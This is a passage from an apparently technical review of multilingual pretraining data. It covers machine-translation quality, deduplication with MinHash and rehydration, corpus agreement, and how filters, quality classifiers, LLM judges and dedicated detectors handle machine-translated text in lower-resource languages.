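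Further training can remove most of these errors. Tang and colleagues collected the model's hallucinations, paired each with a better translation of the same sentence, and trained the model to prefer the better one. Hallucinations fell by 96% on average in the five languages, and by 89% in three others not included in this training.

Machine translation for lower-resource languages has improved more in coverage than in quality. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. They compared each output with a human translation, using two measures of shared words and characters. When the test set was created in 2020, more than half of its languages had no commercial translation system, and now nearly all do.

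All the systems did well in widely spoken languages such as Spanish. For low-resource languages, Google's system was usually the best, and the language models were generally not competitive with it. Some translations into a few languages, including Dinka, a language of South Sudan, scored extremely low. When a language model produced these translations, Bansal and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of hallucination. The Gemini and Claude models tested were small, cheap versions, so larger ones may do better.

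Other findings are more favourable to language models. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study, *WMT24++*, in which leading language models beat both Google Translate and DeepL in every language pair tested. The findings probably differ because the studies tested different models and languages, as a system can be excellent in dozens of languages and still fail in Dinka.

A system can produce text in a language without translating into it well. GPT-5.4-mini returned translations in all 36 languages, where an older system might have returned nothing. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, both GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote in Sorani, a different variety. A site owner who can't read the output can't detect a poor translation or the wrong variety. Wider coverage therefore makes it possible to publish bad pages in languages that previously had no machine-translated pages.

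Machine translation doesn't improve steadily. Bansal and colleagues found that Microsoft's translations out of English were worse in 2025 than in 2023 for almost every language. In 2026 they improved for nearly every language, but translations into Tagalog and Somali got much worse. A page's date is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of its translation. Old pages also stay in the archives after translation systems improve. *HPLT 3.0* draws on web crawls going back to 2012, so it can contain machine translations from every generation of software since then, and from before.

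### Machine translation in Wikipedia

A small language's edition of Wikipedia can supply much of the training text in that language. In seven of the language collections in *HPLT 3.0*, Wikipedia supplies at least a quarter of the documents. If volunteers fill such an edition with machine translations, the errors could affect a large part of a model's training text in that language.

The best evidence on such errors is the Open Knowledge Association's count of corrections to its AI translations, described earlier. Unlike the hallucination rates above, that count comes from people who compared translations with their sources, so it can include errors such as a wrong date or a lost negation. Some false content still got past the association's translators, so Wikipedia also depends on other editors to check the articles. A small edition may have few editors with the time and language skills to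 check them, and an unchecked article would keep its errors.

None of the corpus audits would reliably catch an article of this kind, because it is in the right language, consists of full sentences and comes from a respectable site. Machine translation could even make a Wikipedia edition look better in an audit of sentence pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that WikiMatrix has so many bad pairs because people write about the same subject separately in each language, so similar sentences give different facts. An edition translated from English by software would supply far more matching pairs. A high share of correct pairs from an edition could therefore mean that it contains little native text.

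### Do readers' verdicts predict model performance?

Van Noord and colleagues tested whether models perform worse when trained on text that readers dislike. If they do, human audits could serve as an early warning. The study compared four corpora, CC100, MaCoCu, mC4 and OSCAR, and linguists graded 200 paragraphs from each corpus in each available language. In the seven languages that all four corpora cover, 84% of paragraphs from both MaCoCu and OSCAR received one of the top two grades, compared with 79% from CC100 and 64% from mC4.

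The researchers then took XLM-R, an already pretrained multilingual model, and trained it further on each corpus separately, a step called continued pretraining. They did this for Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian, and Serbian and Croatian together, and tested the models on four tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names in text, choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and judging whether a writer is committed to a claim.

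Readers' grades did not predict how well the models performed. The models' average rank across tasks, where 1 is best, was 1.25 for CC100, 2.40 for MaCoCu, 2.80 for mC4 and 3.05 for OSCAR. OSCAR produced the weakest models of the four, although it was one of the two corpora that readers liked best. The original XLM-R ranked below the models from all four corpora, with an average of 4.35.

OSCAR did poorly partly because it had so little Slovenian text that the model went through it 96 times in training. When van Noord and colleagues compared the models after a fifth of the training, when repetition mattered less, OSCAR was about level with MaCoCu and mC4, but CC100 was still ahead. XLM-R's developers had already used CC100 for the original pretraining, which may have given it an advantage, though the researchers expected this to be a disadvantage, if anything, and left the question open.

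van Noord and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Basque by Artetxe and colleagues, *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022). It had a similar design, with people rating several Basque corpora and the researchers training a model on each. It found no clear relationship between a model's performance and either the quality or the size of its corpus.

Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that models can learn to tag words and find names from text that readers consider messy, but much weaker evidence about MT and truthfulness. The linguists graded whether paragraphs were running text, so a corpus of fluent translations could have scored as well as one of native writing. XLM-R also analyses text rather than generating it, and van Noord and colleagues accept that quality might matter more for generative models.

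The two harder tasks were also poor tests of the effect of MT. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the English test of commitment to a claim into all the languages, and the cause-and-effect test into Albanian and Icelandic. A model that had learned from machine-translated text might have an advantage on questions written in the same style. The cause-and-effect scores in Serbian, Albanian and Icelandic were also all between 54% and 61%, so close to the 50% expected from guessing that differences between corpora would be hard to detect.

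Readers' judgments have been somewhat better at predicting the quality of translation systems. Kreutzer and colleagues took 21 languages from their audit and compared the share of correct lines with the scores of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. For translation into English, the share of correct lines had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the scores, while the amount of data had a correlation of 0.66. Multiplying the share by the amount gives the expected number of good sentences, which had a correlation of 0.73. For translation out of English, the correlation with the share of correct lines was only 0.32 and could have been due to chance.

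This comparison across languages also has a weakness, because languages with cleaner data differ in many other ways, including how much data they have. Van Noord and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing corpora within the same language.

Both results could still be right, because the tasks depend on different properties of the data. A model can learn which words are nouns from a sentence that names the wrong prime minister, but a translation system trained on a sentence pair with that error may repeat it. Answering factual questions is more like translation, since it depends on what the text says as well as how it is written. To test the effect on truthfulness, researchers would need to compare corpora that read equally well but contain different numbers of false statements. The readers in these audits did not check whether statements were true.

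## Duplicated and reprinted text

Reading a single page doesn't reveal how many copies of it a corpus contains, so developers use software to compare documents. They usually keep one document from each set of near-duplicates, a step called deduplication. The amount they remove is a rough measure of repetition on the web, though only of repeated wording.

### Repeated crawls and reprinted news

Much of the repetition arises because Common Crawl collects many of the same pages repeatedly. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with about 36 trillion tokens of English from 96 snapshots. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, while removing them across all snapshots left only 4 trillion. The difference of roughly 16 trillion tokens was text repeated between snapshots, presumably in most cases because the same page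 was crawled again. Deduplication across 99 snapshots removed 80% of a similar English corpus, TxT360, according to *Gaperon* (2025).

Pages within one snapshot repeat each other because websites mirror encyclopedias, fill in templates and republish articles. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites an early estimate that 30% of web pages are near-duplicates.

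News agencies distribute stories for reprinting, and the copies often differ. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how Associated Press staff edited a story, local bureaus could edit it again, and newspapers then cut it to fit the page. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured online reprinting in 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019 by 6,877 outlets. The software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of copies involved only two outlets, but 165 groups involved between 11 and 50.

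The researchers also sorted 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match. They found 52 agency stories, 40 articles shared by titles with the same owner, 22 syndicated pieces, 8 press releases and one article republished by an aggregator. The other 27 pairs were different stories with the same boilerplate, such as a paywall notice. Removing boilerplate first eliminated almost all of these false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

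The true share of reprinted articles is higher, because the sample holds only about 28% of the full collection and so had roughly a 28% chance of including the other copy of an article reprinted once. The software also misses stories that a journalist has reworded. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material.

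These figures are for English, and reprinting may be more or less common in other languages. For Somali, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that 18% of about 1.08 million web documents belonged to groups of near-duplicates, and that keeping one from each group removed 11% of the documents. That count covers all kinds of pages, not just news, and uses a stricter definition of a copy. It would also miss cases where two Somali sites each translated the same English agency story in their own words.

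### Repetition by language

*HPLT 3.0* compares two versions of a corpus that covers many languages. The previous version removed near-duplicates only within each crawl or collection, while version 3.0 removed them across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese. The average share of unique segments (short stretches of text within documents) rose from 52% to 73%. The paper gives the change in deduplication as the likely reason, although version 3.0 also added a great deal of new data.

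| Language | Unique segments, HPLT 2.0 | Unique segments, HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer | 32% | 98% |
| Wolof | 36% | 89% |
| Ewe | 43% | 90% |
| Shona | 72% | 80% |
| Sesotho | 74% | 78% |
| Swati | 63% | 62% |
| Czech | 34% | 47% |
| Polish | 33% | 47% |
| North Azerbaijani | 40% | 43% |
| Balinese | 27% | 28% |

In Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia, nearly all the repetition seems to have come from collecting the same documents several times. In Czech, by contrast, more than half of the segments still have copies after deduplication. Deduplication usually compares whole documents, so it leaves in text that recurs on otherwise different pages. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives web templates, announcements and quotations as examples. Spam can also cause repetition, and the name of one betting site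 occurs about 20 million times in the North Azerbaijani collection.

Smaller languages therefore don't always have more repetitive text than larger ones. In many smaller languages, the bigger problem is that the text comes from very few sources.

### Scripture and Wikipedia

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of web text in languages other than English, with a separate collection for each of 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of these collections (about 70%), more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. *HPLT 3.0* has far fewer collections dominated by biblical sites (about 25, as mentioned earlier), but it covers fewer than 200 languages and leaves out most of the smallest.

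In FineWeb2, 642 collections have no more than 100 documents each. The Bible or Wikipedia dominates at least 678 of the 1,226 larger collections, even assuming that one or the other dominates all 642 small ones. However, only 203 collections have 10,000 documents or more, and it is unclear from the totals whether the two sources dominate any of these.

Language identification software may exaggerate the Bible's share. Penedo and colleagues note that the Bible is often the only clean text available for training such software in a small language. Software trained this way could recognise scripture in that language but miss a football report. The Bible-related category also includes text other than scripture, because its list of sites contains the Jehovah's Witnesses website, which also publishes modern articles.

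Deduplication affected Wikipedia and biblical text differently in HPLT. More than 20 collections in version 2.0 took at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia. Only seven did in version 3.0, because the older version often held the same article several times. The biblical share of the Bemba collection rose from 72% to 100%. Each chapter of the Bible is a different document, so a corpus can consist almost entirely of scripture and contain few duplicates. The Bible is repeated mostly across languages, in human translations.

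### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Most developers use MinHash to find near-duplicates. Penedo and colleagues used the same settings for FineWeb and FineWeb2, splitting each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined.

Billions of documents make too many pairs to compare directly, so the software reduces each document to 112 numbers. For each number, it uses a different hash function to assign an effectively random value to every five-word run in the document, then keeps the smallest value. Given two documents, each run that appears in either one is equally likely to have the smallest value. The documents get the same number if that run appears in both, which happens with probability s.

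The software then divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8 and counts two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance that a particular group agrees is s⁸, so the chance of a match is:

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

| Similarity of two documents | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

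If document A matches C and C matches B, the software puts all three in one cluster, even if A and B don't match directly. It then keeps one document from each cluster, chosen at random.

Small edits reduce the similarity quickly, because each word belongs to up to five runs. A 300-word article has 296 runs. If an editor replaces ten widely spaced words, 50 of those runs change, and the two versions share 246 of 346 distinct runs. Their similarity is therefore 0.71, and the chance of a match is about 61%. If the editor replaces 30 such words, the similarity falls to 0.33 and the chance of a match to about 0.2%.

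### Why translations count as separate documents

Penedo and colleagues ran MinHash deduplication on each language separately, so if a publisher translates one English article into forty languages, the corpus can keep all forty translations. Comparing all languages together would make little difference, because a Swahili page and a French page share almost no five-word runs.

Two translations of an article into the same language may both survive as well. If two websites put the same English article through different translation systems, the Swahili versions could easily differ in more than one word in ten. Metales and colleagues tested something similar in English by having three language models reword 200 news articles while keeping every fact, name and number. Their software matched none of the reworded articles to the originals, even with a similarity threshold of only 0.6. It did match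 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and the final 30% of their text.

Developers face the same problem when they remove test questions from training data. Idahl and colleagues note that a search for matching text can miss translated test questions, so they searched their English documents before translating them.

Translations may act as duplicates in training. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 1,000 English documents into Chinese, French and German, and calculated how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In more capable models, a document and its translation consistently produced more similar changes than two unrelated English documents did, but in weaker models they often did not. For a strong model, forty translations of an advice article could therefore act partly like forty copies,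 even in a deduplicated corpus.

### Rehydration

Removing all duplicates treats a page that appeared once the same as a page that appeared fifty times. Penedo and colleagues checked whether the number of copies was related to quality, using the share of documents that their quality filters rejected. In most of the languages they examined, the filters rejected an above-average share of documents with no copies and of those with the most copies, and the smallest share of those with a moderate number. The researchers also trained models on documents with different numbers of copies, and the results closely agreed with the rejection rates.

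The earlier FineWeb project found the same weakness in text without copies. Deduplication across all snapshots left only about 10% of the oldest snapshot's text, and a model trained on that text did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining pages had more advertisements and keyword lists, probably because few other sites copy such pages and they don't stay online for long.

FineWeb2 therefore restores some of the repetition, which its developers call rehydration. It includes a document ten times if documents with that many copies have the lowest rejection rate, only once if their rejection rate is above average, and an intermediate number of times otherwise. Developers disagree about how to weight the most copied documents. TxT360 repeats documents with more than 1,000 copies the most, whereas *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters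 more weight but caps the weight of very large ones because they are likely to be spam or boilerplate.

The table shows how models with 1.46 billion parameters scored after each step of the FineWeb2 pipeline, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The last two columns cover only the general-knowledge tests.

| Language | Before deduplication | After deduplication | After filtering | After rehydration | Knowledge, after filtering | Knowledge, after rehydration |
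|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 | 14.7 | 14.6 |

Deduplication alone raised the score by more than a point only in Russian and Turkish. Rehydration raised the overall score in all six languages, by 1.4 points on average. Reading comprehension rose by 2.3 points on average, but general knowledge hardly changed. Moderately copied documents thus seem to help models handle language, but there is little sign that they teach more facts. The results don't cover Swahili, the smallest of the team's nine test languages.

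The number of copies of a page is a poor indicator of whether it is a translation. A hosted Swahili translation that stays online for years can appear in many snapshots, and rehydration could then give it extra weight.

### Agreement between corpora

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, use repetition between corpora as a sign of quality. Several teams have filtered web text in the same languages, so a document that appears in two or more of their corpora has passed two or more sets of rules. They combined seven existing corpora for Arabic, five for Turkish and six for Hindi, applied their own filters, and used MinHash to find near-duplicates, which made up 41 to 45% of the tokens. Selecting only the documents found in at least two corpora reduced the Arabic text from 178 billion tokens to 54 billion.

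To test the selection, the researchers trained models the same size as those in FineWeb2, each on about 29 billion tokens. The table gives average scores, again on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100. The last two columns show the results when they left out documents that depended on the best single corpus.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora combined | In two or more corpora | All combined, without the best | In two or more, without the best |
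|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.4 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 | not reported | 8.7 |
| Turkish | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 20.3 |

Alrashed and Orabona emphasise the gains over the best single corpus, but the comparison with all corpora combined is a better test of agreement because both sets of documents come from the same sources. In that comparison, agreement helped by 0.8 points in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish and was slightly worse in Hindi. It helped more clearly when the best corpus was excluded, by 0.8 points in Arabic and 1.2 in Turkish. Agreement therefore seems to be some indication of quality, at least when no carefully filtered corpus is available.

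The argument for agreement depends on the teams' filters making different mistakes. If two filters each let through 20% of bad pages independently, only 4% of bad pages will pass both. If they use the same rules, 20% will pass both, because the second filter will catch nothing that the first one missed.

The corpora are far from independent. CulturaX was made by combining and cleaning the multilingual version of C4 and another corpus, yet C4 and CulturaX count as separate sources. Documents found only in these two make up 9.2 of the 28.9 billion Arabic tokens found in exactly two corpora. For these documents, agreement means only that a page in C4 also survived CulturaX's cleaning. Most of the other large corpora also come from Common Crawl and were filtered with similar rules about length, repetition and language.

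Agreement can also reflect how long a page stayed online. Each team used different snapshots, so a page that the crawler kept saving for ten years had more chances to enter several corpora than one that disappeared after a month. A lack of agreement also does not show that a page is bad. The best single Arabic corpus, ArabicWeb24, was also one of the most distinctive, with 94% of its documents surviving deduplication against the others. Alrashed and Orabona call agreement a "sufficient" but not a "necessary" sign of quality.

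For machine-translated text, appearing in several corpora is not even sufficient evidence of quality. A tidy translation that stays online, like the Swahili boating page, can pass every team's rules, and it would then appear in several corpora and count as good text. To test whether this overlap reflects quality or common origin, researchers could take pages that every team could have kept and have readers check whether those kept by more teams are more accurate.

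## How filtering pipelines treat machine-translated text

A fluent machine translation can pass every filter in FineWeb2, because none checks whether a page is a translation. Penedo and colleagues describe no such check in their paper or its appendices. Their filters target faults such as text in the wrong language, leftover menus and repeated lines, so they remove a translation only if it has one of those faults.

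### A translated page in FineWeb2

The table takes the Swahili boating page from the earlier example through the filters, assuming that the translation is fluent and complete.

| Step | What a page needs | Fluent translation |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The label "Swahili" with a confidence of at least 0.3 | Passes |
| Common words | At least two of the language's most common words | Passes |
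| Length and layout | 50 to 100,000 words, with few symbols, unfinished lines or words of unusual length | Passes if the original was tidy |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines or phrases | Passes |
| Word list (some smaller languages only) | At least one word that is rare in other languages | Passes |

Language identification removes far more text in Swahili than in most larger languages. Penedo and colleagues set each language's threshold one standard deviation below the median confidence score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Swahili's threshold was 0.3, which removed 64% of the text that the software had labelled as Swahili, compared with about 5% for Arabic. A model trained on the remaining Swahili text scored 10.9 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100, against 8.8 without a threshold, presumably because much of the removed text was not Swahili. A fluent translation should easily exceed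 0.3. It may even score higher than some native writing, such as a forum post that mixes Swahili with English and slang, because developers usually train such software on formal text.

The rule on common words fails if the word list is wrong. Penedo and colleagues took their lists from Wikipedia where they could, and the one for Dagbani, a language of Ghana, contained many English words. Small editions of Wikipedia often hold English articles that editors have copied to translate later. As a result, about two terabytes of mostly English and German text initially passed as Dagbani, and a corrected list removed more than 99% of it. The corrected rule would also remove pages that a translation plug-in had left in English, but not pages the plug-in had translated.

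Penedo and colleagues tested the layout and repetition rules in three groups, and each group on its own removed between 26% and 47% of the text, averaged over their test languages. They derived the adjustable layout limits from Wikipedia, so a page passes if its punctuation, word lengths and line lengths resemble those of most articles there. A translated page usually keeps the layout of the original, so a Swahili translation of a tidy English article is likely to pass. The repetition rules catch translations in which the software kept repeating a phrase, but not a fluent hallucination or a missing "not".

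For smaller languages that software easily confuses with larger ones, Penedo and colleagues added a list of distinctive words. A word's affinity with a language is the share of its occurrences that are in that language:

$$\text{affinity}(t,l)=\frac{f_{t,l}}{\sum_{l'} f_{t,l'}}$$

Here f_{t,l} is the number of times that word t occurs in reference text in language l, and the sum covers all languages. A word that occurs 90 times in one language and 10 times in all others combined has an affinity of 0.90, which exceeds the threshold of 0.85, so the word goes on the list. The filter keeps a page if it contains at least one listed word, as any real translation would.

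The word lists were meant to remove text in the wrong language, with mixed success. In samples checked by native speakers, the share of documents in the right language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, but only from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, a language of Iran, and from 2% to 4% for Moroccan Arabic. For languages like the last two, most of the text is still in another language, which is a bigger problem than MT for now.

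One exception to the word-list rule could let failed translations through. A page with no listed word can still stay if its web address contains the language's name or code, among other clues. Translation plug-ins often put a language code in the addresses of translated pages, so a page that a plug-in left mostly in English could stay if the earlier steps also missed it.

Penedo and colleagues chose how to set the thresholds by training 207 small models on differently filtered text and keeping the methods that gave the best test results. Those results are a poor measure of any harm from MT, because several of the tests are translated from English, including versions of MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The researchers note that many non-English tests are machine-translated. Models trained on MT may have an advantage on such tests, so a filter that let in more MT could look like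 an improvement.

### Plug-in traces and document scores in HPLT

Translation plug-ins leave traces in a page's HTML. FineWeb2's pipeline discards the HTML near the start, when it extracts the text, so later steps can't use these traces.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) describes a pipeline for version 2.0 that first removes texts whose HTML tags and attributes suggest machine translation. It then strips out menus and other boilerplate before identifying the language. Because the search for machine translation doesn't depend on wording, it should work as well for Sesotho as for French. It misses translations that leave no trace in the HTML, such as when a site owner pastes the output of a translation system into an ordinary page. The paper reports that the data left after the whole extraction stage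 is about a fifteenth the size of the HTML, but this figure doesn't show how much was removed as machine translation.

Few developers disclose how they treat machine-translated text. HPLT's developers say they remove it, while FineWeb2's developers don't describe a step for doing so. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish too little about their training data for outsiders to know whether or how they filter it out.

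*HPLT 3.0* compares models trained on HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb2 in seven European languages, at 2.15 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The two corpora performed about equally well, whereas one might expect HPLT 2.0 to do better if removing pages with plug-in traces greatly improved ordinary test scores. This is weak evidence against a large improvement, because the corpora also differ in their sources, text extraction and deduplication, and none of the seven languages is as short of text as Swahili.

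HPLT's developers also give each document a quality score based on measures of length, signs of odd text, and how well the language of each segment matches that of the whole document. A half-translated page would lose points for mixing languages, but a complete, fluent translation would not obviously score below a native page.

The developers tested the score by training three Spanish models on 100 billion tokens each, using the highest-scoring documents for one, a random sample for another and the lowest-scoring documents for the third. The model trained on the lowest-scoring text was clearly the worst, but the one trained on the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than the one trained on the random sample. The developers saw the same pattern in French, and suggest that the top documents may have been too similar to each other. The score therefore seems able to identify bad text,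 probably including broken translations, but a stricter cut-off would probably not separate native text from fluent MT.

### Perplexity and learned quality classifiers

CCNet, an earlier pipeline that produced the CC100 corpus, filters text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

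where p(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. CCNet uses a small model trained on Wikipedia in the same language, and low perplexity counts as a sign of quality.

Perplexity filtering probably treats good and bad translations very differently. Scrambled word order is hard to predict, so it raises perplexity and makes a page more likely to be dropped. Fluent machine translation tends to use common words and regular sentences, which lowers perplexity. Thompson and colleagues found that sentences available in many languages were more predictable than others. A perplexity filter could therefore score a bland translation above lively native writing, although the effect would depend on how closely each resembled an encyclopedia.

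Newer filters use classifiers that learn from examples of good text. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, built on FineWeb2-HQ, which had trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. Software converts each document into 768 numbers that represent its content. A small neural network then learns to tell good examples from random web pages, and developers keep the pages it scores highest. Models trained on FineWeb2-HQ matched the performance of models trained on all of FineWeb2 with only 15% of the tokens.

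The examples of good text used to train these classifiers could bias them towards MT. FineWeb2-HQ's examples include a multilingual version of MMLU, which people translated from English, and the Aya Collection, much of which is machine-translated. Turki and colleagues added further sources partly because the Aya Collection dominated the examples. The negative examples are random web pages, which contain some MT but also a great deal of native text. A classifier trained on this contrast could learn to treat translated phrasing as a sign of quality.

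Turki and colleagues also trained a single classifier on many languages. They then used each filter to select training text for models with one billion parameters. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Language | No quality filter | Classifier for that language | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |

Another of their experiments suggests that the classifiers' scores depend little on whether a text sounds native. They trained one classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with the French classifier's, and the French model trained on its selection had slightly higher average accuracy than the one trained on the French classifier's selection. With no French examples, the classifier can hardly have learned what makes French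 idiomatic, so it must rely mostly on features that languages share, such as subject matter, structure and formatting. Turki and colleagues can't say which of these matter most. Translation preserves nearly all of them, so a good English page should keep most of its score when machine-translated into French.

One of their changes might remove some of the shallow articles that publishers translate in bulk. For bad examples, they replaced random pages with fluent pages of little use, such as repetitive instructions, which an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. This improved results in French and Spanish. The boating page might score worse under such a classifier, but so would its English original, because the classifier would be responding to the content.

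Other developers train their classifiers on machine-translated text. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes MuRating, which uses machine translation and the combined scores of several English classifiers to cover 17 languages. The paper also presents a related method for extending English classifiers to any language. If developers give each translated page the score of its English original, the training data contains no examples of good pages marked down because of translation errors. The classifier could then give a high score to a translation that changed a dose or dropped a negation.

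Large language models can also judge text quality. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, for example, had Llama 3 rate the educational value of English pages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, found that such judges favor machine-translated text. They took 200 items in each of 30 languages from a reading-comprehension test and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choose between a human-written version and a machine-made one. They produced the machine version by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back.

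The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted only consistent choices, because some judges favour whichever text comes first. If GPT-4o made the same choice twice for 150 of 200 pairs, and chose the machine version in 60 of those, the bias would be 60 divided by 150, or 0.40. The measured bias was small in languages with a lot of digital text and much larger in lower-resource languages. GPT-4o tended to choose texts that were easier to predict from their English translation, and texts whose representation inside a language model was closer to that of English.

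This is the most direct evidence that an automatic judge can favour MT, but it doesn't come from a pretraining filter. GPT-4o compared two versions of the same passage, whereas a filter usually scores each web page separately. The human-written passages in languages other than English were themselves translations from English, so the preference for MT over native writing could be larger or smaller. Still, a developer using a language model to select good Swahili pages would have reason to check whether it was favouring MT.

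### Detecting machine translation from its wording

A developer could instead add a filter that detects machine translation from the text alone. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen tested whether this is feasible in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. They collected human translations of legislation, medical material, conversation and encyclopedic text, and had several systems translate the same source sentences. Each detector was given only the translation and classified it as human or machine.

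The study used four open models and three commercial models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as translation systems for English and Spanish, and only the open models for Swahili and Afrikaans. The three commercial models also served as detectors. The table shows how often each one flagged a text as machine-translated (MT) when it had no examples to learn from. The first figure in each cell is MT recall, the share of machine translations flagged, and the second is the share of human translations wrongly flagged.

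| Language and type of text | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 23% / 26% | 16% / 32% | 20% / 26% |
| Spanish, legislation | 60% / 12% | 58% / 16% | 57% / 14% |
| Afrikaans, encyclopedic (FLORES+) | 31% / 18% | 23% / 22% | 26% / 20% |
| Afrikaans, conversation | 33% / 19% | 25% / 21% | 24% / 20% |
| Swahili, encyclopedic (FLORES+) | 27% / 23% | 25% / 27% | 14% / 25% |
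| Swahili, conversation | 37% / 17% | 46% / 23% | 38% / 20% |

Except in Spanish, the models labelled most human and machine translations as human. On English legislation, all three models flagged human translations as machine-translated more often than they flagged actual machine translations, which is worse than guessing. Giving the models six labelled examples did not reliably help, and in Spanish it cut recall for machine translations from around 60% to around 35%.

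Suppose a developer has 1,000 Swahili texts, 400 of them MT, and filters them with Claude Opus 4 at the rates in the FLORES+ row. The filter removes 108 of the machine translations (27%) and 138 of the human texts (23%), leaving 292 machine translations and 462 human texts. The MT share falls only from 40% to 38.7%, and the developer loses more human texts than machine translations.

In general, if p is the MT share before filtering, r is the MT recall and h is the share of human texts that the filter correctly keeps, the new share is

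$$p'=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)h}$$

The MT share falls only if r and h add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.04 for Claude Opus 4 but 0.89 for GPT-5, so filtering the same 1,000 texts with GPT-5 would raise the MT share to 43.3%. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to measure r and h in the language concerned before relying on one.

Classifiers trained for the task do much better, especially on longer passages. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 110,000 examples each in English and Spanish and 3,000 each in Swahili and Afrikaans. They trained separate versions on single sentences and on passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of MT recall and the share of human texts correctly kept. Guessing would score 50%.

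| Language and type of text | mDeBERTa, one sentence | mDeBERTa, 300 tokens | XLM-R, one sentence | XLM-R, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| Spanish, legislation | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili, conversation | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

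Longer passages helped in every row except XLM-R on English legislation, since they are more likely than a single sentence to contain a clue that the text was machine-translated. Web pages are often longer than 300 tokens, so a filter could also combine the classifier's predictions for several passages from the same page.

The classifiers had trouble with unfamiliar subjects. The English ones were trained on European Union legislation and were barely better than guessing on single sentences of medical text. They flagged about 69% of the machine translations and about two-thirds of the human ones. A filter like this would delete a lot of good text when applied to kinds of writing missing from its training examples.

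Unfamiliar translation systems caused a smaller but consistent drop in MT recall. In English and Spanish, recall was 6 to 12 percentage points lower for the three commercial systems, which the classifiers had not seen in training, than for the four open ones. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests included no unfamiliar systems, so their results may overstate how well the classifiers work on the web, where translations come from many systems built over decades. Older systems might be easier to detect because their output is worse, but Yemanberhan and colleagues did not test any.

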